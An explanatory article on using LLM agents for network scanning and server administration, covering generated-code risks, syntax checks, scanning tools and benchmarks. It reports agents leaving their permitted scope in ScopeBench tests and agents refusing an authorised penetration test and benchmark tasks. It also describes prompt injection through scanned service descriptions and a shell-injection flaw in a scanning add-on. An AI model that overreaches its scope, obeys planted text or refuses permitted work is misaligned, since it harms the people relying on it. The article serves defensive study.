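# Using LLM agents for network scanning and server administration, and the risks of running the code they generate

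## What these agents are and what they are asked to do

A language-model agent is a computer system that takes a request in ordinary words, such as "find out which machines on our office network accept remote logins", and works on it by running commands that a language model writes. System administrators, the people who maintain an organisation's servers and networks, also ask agents to find out why a server is slow, check what the firewall lets through, or install waiting updates. Administrators have done such work for decades by typing commands themselves and by writing scripts, which are files of commands that run in order.

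A language model on its own only produces text. Running it in a loop makes it an agent. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide each turn of the loop into planning, acting and observing, and do not count a system without the loop as an agent.

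For the office request, the loop could run as follows. The model receives the request, standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. It produces a command that displays the network address of the computer it is working from. A separate program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces a command for a scanner, which the program also runs. After reading the scanner's output, the model may request a more detailed scan of one machine, and it writes an answer once it has nothing more to run. In HackerTarget's *Giving an LLM command line access to Nmap*, a write-up of a small experiment with the scanner Nmap, Google's Gemini Flash followed much the same steps. It looked up the local address, ran Nmap to scan ports, then ran it again for a more detailed check.

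The scaffold is the software around the model. It holds the model's instructions, gives it tools and runs its actions. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, while *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, uses "harness" for the whole layer. The scaffold also determines how much of a session stays available to the model. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, and when a session exceeds that limit, Claude Code condenses it into a summary. The summary can omit detailed instructions from early in the session, so an administrator who began by typing "leave the accounting servers alone" cannot assume that the model still has that instruction.

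The shell is the most important tool a scaffold can offer for server work. A shell is a program that accepts typed lines of text, called shell commands, which tell the operating system to do things such as list files or install software. Unlike a tool built only to read log files, a shell tool can do anything the user's account can do. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

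### Addresses, ports and the answers to a probe

A model asked to scan "our office network" must first translate that phrase into a range of IP addresses. Each machine has an IP address, which the network uses to deliver data to it. The older and still common kind is 32 bits long, and people write it as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.168.8.3. They write a range of addresses with a slash and the number of leading bits that stay the same. In 10.0.0.0/24, the first 24 bits are fixed and the other 8 vary, so the range covers 2^8 = 256 addresses, from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.255. With /16 instead of /24, it would cover 2^16 = 65,536. The request doesn't give a range, so the model has to infer one, perhaps from the address of the machine it runs on. It can easily get this wrong if the office has several ranges or shares a building's network with other tenants.

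"Remote logins" is vague too. A machine can run many services at once, and ports numbered from 1 to 65,535 keep their traffic separate. The usual service for logging in to a server remotely is SSH (Secure Shell), which gives the user an encrypted connection to a shell on the server and by convention listens on port 22. Nmap's *Port Scanning Overview*, a chapter of the scanner's manual, also lists Telnet (the unencrypted service that SSH replaces) on port 23, Microsoft's remote desktop service on 3389 and the screen-sharing system VNC on 5900. Someone has to choose which of these count as remote logins. Checking port 22 on 256 addresses takes 256 probes, not counting repeats. Checking the 1,000 most common ports, Nmap's default, takes up to 256,000, and checking every port takes up to nearly 17 million. Checking only port 22 can miss remote logins, because services don't have to use their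 conventional ports. The machine in HackerTarget's example had SSH on port 22 and also a browser-based remote desktop on port 8093.

A port scan sends probes to these numbered entry points to learn which services answer. For a service like SSH the probe can be a packet that asks to open a connection. Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques* sets out how to read the result: a packet that agrees to the connection marks the port as open, a reset marks it as closed, and silence after several attempts, or one of certain error messages, marks it as filtered. (Nmap has further labels for types of scan that cannot tell these states apart.)

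An open port shows only that some application is listening there, which doesn't fully answer the administrator's question. A basic scanner names the service by looking up the port number in a list, so "22, SSH" is a guess until the scanner exchanges some data with the application. Even then the scanner can be wrong. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) point out that a security-conscious administrator can alter the text a service sends to new connections. The application may also reject every client that is not on an approved list, and an open port doesn't show who has an account. If the agent reports a login service that doesn't exist, the error is a false positive, and if it overlooks one that does, the error is a false negative.

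A closed port shows that the machine is on and the probe reached it, but that nothing was listening on that port at the time. Someone may start SSH there later, or it may already be running on another port.

"Filtered" usually points to a firewall, a set of rules that control which network traffic may reach or leave a machine. The rules may be in a separate device, a router or software on the machine itself. Most firewalls drop unwanted probes without replying. Because a dropped probe looks the same as one lost on a busy network, the scanner sends it again, which slows the scan a great deal. A filtered result doesn't show whether SSH is running behind the firewall. The result also depends on where the scanner is. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* gives the example of a port that appears open from the same network and, at the same time, filtered from across the internet. An agent on the guest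 wireless network and an agent in the server room can therefore give the administrator different lists that are both correct.

Some machines will be on neither list. A laptop that was off or a server behind a strict firewall returns nothing, and Scarfone and colleagues stress that a scan lists only the devices that responded. An agent can properly report only which machines had something listening on the chosen ports, as seen from one place at one time.

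### Reading, probing and changing

How much harm an agent can do depends on whether it is reading a server's state, probing other machines or changing a server.

Reading means running commands that display information, such as free disk space, recent log entries, the firewall's rules, or the list of services that are listening. Scarfone and colleagues write that this kind of examination typically doesn't affect the systems. They still want only administrators and people with similar training to fetch configuration files from a router or firewall, to avoid accidental changes or deletions. Reading also carries a privacy risk, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the text that the model processes. If the model runs on a provider's computers, that text leaves the organisation.

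An agent also needs root privileges just to read some security settings. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, these privileges allow it to change anything on a server, including the startup files, so an administrator who wants it only to inspect the settings may end up letting it rewrite them. Starting an SSH service on its standard port, 22, also requires root, because Unix systems let only root start a service on a port below 1,024. This restriction prevents an ordinary user from setting up a fake login service on port 22 to collect passwords.

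Probing sends traffic to machines other than the one the agent is on, and some of them may belong to other people. It takes up bandwidth and can slow a network. Scarfone and colleagues warn that any direct interaction with a system can halt it unexpectedly and that some scans cause failures in older systems, though the danger is smaller the closer a scan stays to normal traffic. A request to connect to port 22 is ordinary traffic, but an agent may run a heavier scan without being told to. In HackerTarget's example, the user asked the model to "gather as much information as you can" about one machine, and Gemini chose a scan that also tries to identify the operating system and software versions and runs a set of test scripts. Scans can also set off intrusion alarms, and someone then has to find out whether the scan was harmless.

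Changing a server includes installing software, editing firewall rules, restarting services and deleting old logs. The effects remain after the task ends. For example, a wrong firewall rule can block port 22 and lock out an administrator who has no other way to reach the server. Some scaffolds, including Claude Code, save copies of files before the model edits them, but Anthropic notes that these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases.

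The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes similar distinctions. It lets a tool's supplier label the tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems, and it treats an unlabelled tool as risky on every count. The labels are only hints, because a supplier can mislabel a tool and a label doesn't restrict what the tool does. They are nearly useless for a shell, which can read, probe and change systems, so the only way to know what it will do is to look at the command.

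Tasks also shift from one kind of work to another. If the administrator's computer has no scanner, an agent given the office request may install one, changing that computer even though the request was about other machines.

### Code that no administrator has reviewed

Generated code is a command or script that the model writes during the task. A script that a colleague wrote last year might look similar and return the same information, but somebody has already read and run it, and it will execute the same lines next time. An agent that gets the same request twice may scan a different range or different ports the second time, or use a different tool.

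Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. It recommends the simplest solution that will do the job. By that standard, a weekly check for open SSH ports calls for an ordinary script. Agents are more useful when nobody can predict the steps, such as when finding out why a server has become slow. Even HackerTarget, which is enthusiastic about using models with Nmap, concedes that a model probably adds very little for someone who already knows Nmap, and expects the benefit to come when the model can choose among ten or twenty tools. An administrator can also have an agent write a script, then read it, test it, and keep it to run without the agent.

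Generated code runs with the administrator's rights because the operating system applies the permissions of the administrator's account to any command run from it, whether a person or a model wrote the command. Willison concludes that an agent with a shell tool can do anything its user could do by typing. If the administrator is logged in as root, the model effectively has root access too.

An LLM cannot be held accountable for the code it writes. A manager can ask a colleague who wrote a bad script what went wrong, and can retrain or discipline that colleague, but none of this works on a model. Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, therefore requires a human to take responsibility for AI-generated contributions. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line that certifies a contribution. Only a human may add it, and that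 person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. This suits a project where people review code before using it. An agent on a live server may write and run a command within seconds, leaving the operator responsible for something no human has read.

The limits on such code therefore have to come from outside it. Scope is the set of machines and actions that the person with authority over them has permitted. For the office request, the scope might allow the agent to scan the login ports in one address range but not to try logging in. Overreach is when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed without an attacker causing it, such as by trying a password on one of the machines to see whether it works.

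A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) to limit which files and networks running code can reach. The office request would be impossible in a sandbox with no network access, so an agent that scans needs some access. Egress control restricts that access by limiting, from outside the agent, which network addresses the agent's code can contact.

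Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. This happens because language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from those somebody else has planted in the material, as the Model Context Protocol project explains. An agent with shell access can act on a planted instruction by running commands.

Scanning is also dual use: the same tool or skill serves both defenders and attackers. Nmap's manual advises administrators to scan their own networks regularly and shut down services nobody needs, and notes that attackers regularly take the same inventory to look for software they know how to break into. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reconnaissance as gathering information about a target before an attack, and penetration testing as a simulated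 attack by authorised experts or AI systems to find weaknesses to fix. An identical probe to port 22 can be part of either.

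## How a request becomes a script that runs

Ordinary software handles most of the steps between an administrator's request and the first probe on the network. The language model writes a script, but other programs assemble the model's instructions, extract the code from its reply, check the code and run it. *Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Härer, 2025) describes a prototype in which each step is easy to see. Felix Härer, of the University of Applied Sciences Northwestern Switzerland, built it to try out a common format for describing agents that use different models, and tested it on small server and network security tasks.

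### Härer's prototype, step by step

Each agent starts as a specification, a file in a structured text format (JSON) that lists the prompts to send to the model, the actions to perform on each reply, and stored values such as address ranges and file names. The network agent's prompt is a request to scan the local network for reachable machines with commonly exposed ports, and it has a placeholder for the address range.

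When the agent runs, the program replaces the placeholder with the stored range, which is 10.1.1.0/24 in the published example. Somebody chose that range beforehand, so the model doesn't have to work out what "the local network" means, but it does have to copy the range correctly into its script. Standing instructions cover using the Python programming language on Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux.

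The model's reply may contain explanations as well as code, so the program saves the reply to a file and extracts the code. Extraction can go wrong, for example if the reply offers two versions of the script. The program then checks the syntax of the extracted code and runs it on the Ubuntu host.

Next, the program extracts the IP addresses from the script's output and compares them with the address of a machine that the scan should find. For a different task, such as copying a file, the agent could compute a checksum (a short code derived from the file's contents) and compare it with the one the file should have. The specification can also make the next step depend on the result of the test.

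Looking for one known address is a weak test of a scan, because a script that scanned 65,536 addresses instead of 256 would also find the expected machine and pass. The test also requires knowing the answer in advance, which an administrator exploring an unfamiliar network does not. In the published example, the expected machine is 10.11.1.24, but the range 10.1.1.0/24 ends at 10.1.1.255, so the scan could not find it. Härer reports that the models completed the network tasks, so the error is presumably only in the printed version. On a working network, an extra digit like this could send probes to somebody else's machines.

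An agent can also pass its results to a second agent that writes a report. In Härer's example, the program copies the server's address, the address range and the scan result into the second agent's prompt, which asks for potentially vulnerable services and recommendations for dealing with them. If the scan missed a machine, even a thorough-sounding report will probably omit it. The scan result can also include descriptions that services send out about themselves, so anyone who controls one of the scanned machines can use such a description for prompt injection.

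In Anthropic's terms, this is closer to a workflow than an agent because the program fixes the order of the steps, but the model still determines everything inside the script.

### Four tasks out of four

Härer gave each model four server tasks and four network tasks, which included assessing a firewall's configuration and scanning a local network. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 each completed all eight. A much smaller version of R1, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), completed all four network tasks but only two of the four server tasks. In one failure, its shell command for a firewall task had a syntax error, and in the other, its command for producing a report was incomplete. All the models, including the small one, had correctly answered Härer's ten multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, so their quiz scores did not show which would fail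 the server tasks.

Härer calls the three large models state of the art, which was fair when the paper came out in 2025, but several generations of models have replaced them since.

Even for those models, a score of four out of four is weak evidence of a high success rate. If a model succeeds at each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks, it completes all four with probability p^4. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score about 66% of the time. A model with a true rate of 47%, which fails at more than half of such tasks, would still get one about 5% of the time.

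Combining the server and network tasks gives eight successes out of eight, which raises the lower bound on the success rate from 47% to about 69%. To be equally confident that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, an administrator would need to see 59 successes in a row. Pooling the three large models' results into 24 successes out of 24 adds little evidence, because all three did the same eight tasks, which may have been easy.

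*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more generally against the usual formula for margins of error, which assumes a large number of independent tests. Evaluations of language models rarely meet that assumption. When a model passes four out of four tests, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which would imply certainty that the model never fails. The paper recommends methods designed for small samples. Härer also reports no repeat runs, although the same model can write a different script the next time. The tests do support Härer's more modest conclusion that the design is feasible.

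### What a syntax check catches

The small model's firewall command had the kind of error that syntax checks are meant to catch. Bash, a very common Linux shell, has a mode that reads a script without running it and reports errors such as a missing closing quotation mark. Otherwise, Bash runs a script piece by piece as it reads it, so an error on line 40 may appear only after the first 39 lines have changed the server. Python reads the whole file before it runs anything, so a syntax error stops a Python script at the start. But a Python script can contain shell commands, which Python's check treats as plain text.

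Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much such checks catch, using 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. A fifth of the commands were valid, and the rest were divided equally among four kinds of error: bad syntax, a program that doesn't exist, wrong long options, and wrong short options. Checking the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Also comparing the options with each program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but the checker then rejected 10% of the valid commands because it had failed to extract some real options from the help text. Althoubi's solution is to block a command only when its syntax is bad or its program doesn't exist, and to issue a warning when an option looks doubtful. The whole check typically takes under three milliseconds.

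The figure of one half comes from the test's design, since Althoubi made the four kinds of error equally common. Althoubi also confirmed the syntax errors and missing programs with the same tools that detected them, which guaranteed a perfect score on both. The study gives good evidence that these checks add almost no overhead and that the two exact ones raise no false alarms. It cannot show what share of an agent's own mistakes the checks would catch, because Althoubi made the errors by altering valid commands.

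None of these checks can verify that a command does what the user wanted. A scan of the wrong address range passes all of them, and so does a command that deletes this year's logs instead of last year's. Althoubi distinguishes clean failures, where the action doesn't take effect and the agent detects this, from silent failures, where the action takes effect in the wrong place and no error appears. Bad syntax usually causes a clean failure even without a check. Silent failures do more damage, and Althoubi's checker can't rule them out because it has no access to what the user wanted.

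Some agents edit a file by line number, with an instruction such as "replace lines 40 to 52". Althoubi found that these edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files that had shifted by a single line since the agent read them. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced failed cleanly when they could not find a unique match. Althoubi tested Python files, but the same corruption can happen to a firewall's configuration file if a colleague adds a line at the top while the agent is working.

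Whole scripts leave more room for valid code that does the wrong thing. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 179 tasks that each required a multi-line Bash script. Scripts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) passed a syntax check on 97.77% of the tasks and a functional test on 91.06%. Only 56.42% passed both and also drew no warnings from ShellCheck, which looks for common mistakes in shell scripts.

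The last figure overstates the danger, because ShellCheck also flags minor style issues. The functional tests are too lenient, since they run in a temporary folder, with stand-ins for outside programs where a script needs them, and a script can pass without ever running on a real server. Some of the weaker models passed more functional tests than syntax checks, so some of their scripts passed the functional tests despite being invalid Bash.

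ShellCheck looks for mistakes such as missing quotation marks around a variable. Suppose a script stores the filename "old logs" in a variable and then deletes that file. Without quotation marks around the variable, Bash reads two names, and the script deletes the files "old" and "logs" if they exist. The script is valid and may work for years before it is given a filename with a space. Yu and colleagues consider such a script more dangerous than one that fails outright, because it can run partway and leave the system in an inconsistent state before anyone notices.

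The main example is an update script written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from 2024. The script was supposed to stop a service, download the new version and restart it. It looked plausible, but it used a made-up folder path and did not handle a failed download, so it could have restarted a half-updated application.

Some analysers check more than syntax. *Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, which works out what a script would do to the file system and looks for scripts that might accidentally delete a system directory. This works because hardly anyone wants to delete a system directory. It's much harder to detect that a script will delete the wrong one of two ordinary folders.

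The same problem affects infrastructure as code, in which administrators describe servers and networks in files and a cloud provider's software creates them. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a valid file that names an outdated system image. The file passes the syntax check but fails when the provider tries to create the server. That failure alerts the administrator, but a file can also deploy successfully without producing what the user wanted. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) cites earlier research in which repeated testing and correction helped models produce files that deployed successfully, but the results matched the user's intent far less often.

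### How much to leave to the model

In Härer's prototype, the model writes the whole script. A developer could instead give the model a fixed tool and let it supply only the inputs, or prepare the scripts in advance and let it choose among them.

HackerTarget's experiment used a fixed tool, the llm-tools-nmap plugin. In *Large Language Models can run tools in your terminal with LLM 0.26*, Willison (2025) explains that the model names a function and its inputs in a set format, and the underlying program then runs that function. With the plugin, the model might name the quick scan function and a target address, and the plugin would build the Nmap command.

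Most of the plugin's functions fix the kind of scan, but Cyber Security News lists a general one that accepts custom options. It lets the model request nearly any scan that Nmap offers, even if the user installed the plugin only for quick scans. Kali Linux's *llm-tools-nmap* (2025) offers the plugin as a ready-made package for Kali, a version of Linux for security testing, but HackerTarget tested it only in isolated environments and warns against using it on live systems. Fixed functions also don't make up for a weak model, since most of the small models that HackerTarget ran on the user's own computer struggled to get any results from them.

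In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the model less to do. AEGIS is a Singapore Armed Forces system that prepares scenarios for cyber defence exercises. It starts by scanning the exercise network, where it can log in to every machine. Scripts list each machine's software, services and listening ports. The model then chooses further scans based on the services found, and scripts with preset options run them. Tung and colleagues compare this to human testers reusing commands from a playbook. Each machine also scans the ports of every other machine, so that the map is correct from more than one place on the network.

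Before a 2025 exercise with 46 machines, AEGIS found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers had not intended. This is encouraging, but Tung and colleagues mention it only as an incidental discovery, and they evaluated the exercise scenarios rather than the scanner's accuracy.

| | Model writes the code | Model supplies inputs to a fixed tool | Model chooses among fixed scripts |
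|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Härer's prototype | llm-tools-nmap | The scanner in AEGIS |
| Flexibility | Anything the language and the account's rights allow | Whatever the tool's functions offer | Only the scans that somebody has prepared |
| Predictability | Low, since each run can produce a new script | Good if the functions fix the kind of scan, poor if one accepts free-text options | High, since only the selection varies |
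| Ease of audit | Somebody has to read every new script | Somebody reads the tool once, then the record of inputs | Somebody reads the scripts once, then the record of choices |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for an assistant that manages files. With a full shell, the assistant could in principle do everything asked of it, but it might also delete many files by accident, even without an attacker. If the designers hard-code the possible actions and feed no results back to the model, instructions planted in a file cannot reach the model, but the designers have to do most of the work themselves.

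The AEGIS scanner doesn't go quite that far, because its model receives information about the running services before selecting a scan. A misleading service description could therefore influence which scan it selects, though not the preset options. Other models in AEGIS interpret some of the raw output, so the summary can be wrong even when the script is fixed. Auditing any of these designs requires keeping the original output. HackerTarget notes that Willison's program can display Nmap's full output alongside the model's answer and log prompts and responses.

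The designs can also be mixed. AEGIS has a separate agent that writes its own commands but uses a placeholder for each address. A program inserts the real address from its map of the network just before the command runs. Tung and colleagues did this to stop the model from inventing addresses. Härer's program fills in its placeholder before the model writes anything, so the model can still miscopy the address range. An administrator who wants the flexibility of generated code could have a program insert the addresses afterwards, as AEGIS does, with little extra work.

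### When a fixed tool doesn't check its inputs

A fixed tool is unsafe if it passes its inputs on unchecked. Some tools build a command by pasting the target into a line of text and giving that line to a shell. Certain characters have special meanings in a shell, so a target that contains them can change what the command does. The model, or anyone who can influence the target it supplies, can then effectively run shell commands instead of just scans. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an agent restricted to a few specific commands can run arbitrary code in this way.

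ClawHub's *Nmap Pentest Scans* (2026), the listing for a scanning add-on to the agent program OpenClaw, records a flaw of this kind. VirusTotal, a service that checks software for malware, audited the add-on on 11 May 2026 and found that it inserts the target into its commands without first making that text safe for the shell. If an agent ran those commands, a maliciously written target could make the agent's machine run any command. The add-on checks authorisation and scope, but VirusTotal concluded that these checks don't remove the risk. The listing still shows the result as "Pass", so an administrator who looked only at the label would miss the flaw.

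Programmers have long been able to prevent this by passing the target to the scanner as a separate piece of data that no shell interprets. samcsta's *mcp-nmap* describes a small scanning tool that takes this approach. The tool checks each target against a list of permitted addresses before it starts Nmap, builds the command itself from a few defined options, and accepts no free text. By default, it stops any scan after two minutes. It leaves out Nmap's script scans and operating-system detection, so it could not have run the broad scan that Gemini chose in HackerTarget's example.

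## How well agents perform on live networks and servers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence of how agents cope with thousands of machines that people rely on. Härer's eight small tasks cannot show this. In the 2025 study, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI asked ten cybersecurity professionals and eight agents to find and prove as many security weaknesses as they could in a working university network.

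The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separate blocks of addresses). Anyone on the internet could reach seven subnets, while the other five required an encrypted connection into the private network. Most of the machines ran Unix-like systems. The university already checked the network for known weaknesses every month. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

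Six of the eight agents already existed: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, the research systems Incalmo and MAPTA, and the research scaffold CyAgent, which the team ran with two models. The other two were versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold the team built for long tasks. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a to-do list and gives jobs to sub-agents, which can work at the same time. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. If the supervisor stops early, the scaffold summarises the work so far, clears the model's context and starts a new session. One version ran entirely on GPT-5. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

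### Scores and rankings

Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the weakness was to detect and exploit. Participants who exploited a weakness received all its exploitation points. Those who only confirmed that it existed received none of these points and had a fifth of their value subtracted from the finding's score. For example, if a weakness was worth 2 points for severity, 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation, exploiting it earned 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 points, and only confirming it earned 2 + 2 − 1.6 = 2.4.

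This rule suits a hacking contest better than it suits an administrator, who would often prefer the agent to stop once it has confirmed a problem. It also has no penalty for false reports, which take time to check.

| Participant | Rank out of 15 | Reports submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
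| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but eight of those professionals submitted no invalid reports. The GPT-5 version submitted eleven reports, of which four were wrong and one was a duplicate. It finished 0.2 points ahead of a professional whose four reports were all valid, so even a tiny penalty for invalid reports would have reversed their order.

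The ranking is also rough because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, they had too few participants for statistical tests. In addition, they designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the strongest professionals had worked on this same network, which may have helped ARTEMIS there.

Three agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled while gathering information. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, although both had much more time. The same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS, so refusal depends partly on the scaffold around the model.

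The scaffold also affected results greatly. GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, it had scored almost the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%), so an organisation relying on those scores would have had little reason to choose ARTEMIS over CyAgent.

### Strengths, weaknesses and cost

ARTEMIS was good at following up on scan results. When a scan showed something interesting, it immediately assigned a sub-agent to that machine, with up to eight running in parallel. By contrast, one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable directory server early on but never went back to it.

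Working through text commands helped ARTEMIS in one case and hurt it in another. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a serious weakness in an old server-management system, which the professionals gave up on because modern browsers refused to load its web page. But ARTEMIS missed a critical weakness that 80% of the professionals found in a Windows machine they could operate through a graphical remote-control page. It reported some minor problems with the page and moved on.

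Trouble with graphical pages also caused false reports. After a failed login attempt, a web server sent ARTEMIS back to the login page with the standard code for success, and ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in because of that code. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the failure immediately.

The team later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it then found each of them at least once. It therefore seems to have more trouble recognising what deserves a closer look than carrying out the technical work.

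The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour, far less than the roughly $60 for a professional on the average US salary, but it came seventh, with 55% of its reports valid. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour. These figures cover only payments for the models, not the people who supervised them. Paying someone $20 an hour to watch the GPT-5 version would more than double its cost, not counting the cost of checking its reports.

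All of these agents ran on models from 2025, so newer models would probably score higher. The supervision problem is harder to settle.

### Would the agents have stayed in scope unwatched?

A researcher watched every agent's actions live and could end a run by stopping the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The university's IT department had trained these researchers, who were computer science students with experience in networking and security, and one of its staff also monitored the network for problems. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the permitted addresses or do anything unsafe.

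This is good evidence as far as it goes. The watchers saw nothing out of scope to stop, so the agents apparently kept to the permitted addresses because of their instructions and scaffolds. But only five of the eight agents did any substantial work. As with Härer's small tests, so few clean runs cannot rule out a high failure rate, in this case up to about 45% per run. (The long runs contained many separate actions, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger than a count of five suggests.)

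The agents also had little reason to leave the scope, because it contained plenty of weaknesses. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) tested the opposite situation, with 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by leaving the stated scope. The best of eight models stayed in scope 86.7% of the time and the worst 34.4%. A second agent that reviewed the failed attempts found 331 in which the agent had left the scope, which a check of whether it had reached its goal would have missed.

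Caldwell's tasks are deliberately extreme. Most network scans don't force an agent to choose between finishing the task and obeying its limits, but some do. For example, a firewall might block an agent from scanning servers that an administrator wants checked, while another machine outside the permitted range can reach them. An agent told to produce a complete list would then have a reason to use that machine.

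The comparison is also limited because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. Without that arrangement, the university's defences would block an unattended agent more often, and it would probably find less.

The study therefore supports using agents for authorised testing with a list of permitted addresses, a person watching and an IT department ready to respond. It gives much weaker support for leaving an agent to run unattended overnight. Even one person watching may not be enough, since they would struggle to follow eight sub-agents closely enough to stop a bad command in time.

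### Repairing a broken service

Looking after servers also means repairing them, and the most useful benchmarks for repair come from site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems in which an agent has to diagnose and fix a live test system running on Kubernetes, software that manages applications spread over many machines.

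In one problem, the benchmark starts a small social network with simulated users, then changes the configured port number of the service that handles user accounts. Other parts of the application can no longer reach that service, so requests fail. The agent can read logs and performance measurements and run commands that inspect or change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the fault and submits again when it considers the work finished.

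A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions: three on whether the agent found the right component, three on whether it described the fault correctly (including details such as the wrong port number), and three on whether it judged the extent of the damage correctly. The diagnosis needs seven yeses to pass, so it fails if it gets a no on all three questions in any group. When a human expert graded 100 diagnoses, the expert and the model agreed on 95. For the repair, a program checks that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy again, for example by measuring how many user requests succeed.

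Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, getting both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs. That fell to 53.7% when Clark and colleagues added harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program briefly stopping. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and sometimes ignored evidence of a different cause.

Agents did much worse on faults below the level of the application. Claude Code succeeded in 60.8% of runs on problems taken from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, but in only 28.2% on 13 problems of new kinds. One of the new problems simulated a disk that sometimes failed to read data. The agents blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk. As a precaution, an administrator could have the agent check the hardware before it changes any software.

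### Scores in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models that Clark and colleagues tested. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through text commands, has more recent results. Its tasks include configuring systems and recovering from failures, but also writing software and analysing scientific data, so it measures general command-line skill more than server administration.

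Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, solving 64.8% of the 66 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows with 61.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved 58.2%. All four models came out in September 2026. The best models solved only about 34% when the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0 in July.

Part of that rise comes from changes to the benchmark. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired others and gave agents up to eight hours per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 34.4% to 37.3% and Claude Fable 5's from 33.8% to 44.5%, although the models had not changed. Progress on version 4.0 alone was still fast. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5 by 20 points three months after Fable 5's release in June.

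The team looks for difficult tasks and removes any that the newest models always solve, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would succeed at an ordinary job. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% on version 2.1, which is older and easier but also consists of tasks chosen to be hard. Refusals also lower scores. The team dropped two tasks because models refused them, and refusals cause many of the remaining errors.

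An agent on call faces a different difficulty, because new faults can arrive before it finishes the previous repair. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a running application for 90 minutes. About sixty faults arrived in the first hour, with around six active at once on average. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes, the agent received the full list of alerts and could act on them.

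For each fault, an agent earned a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for locating its cause, and a third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per round to diagnose faults and plan repairs. A program without a language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

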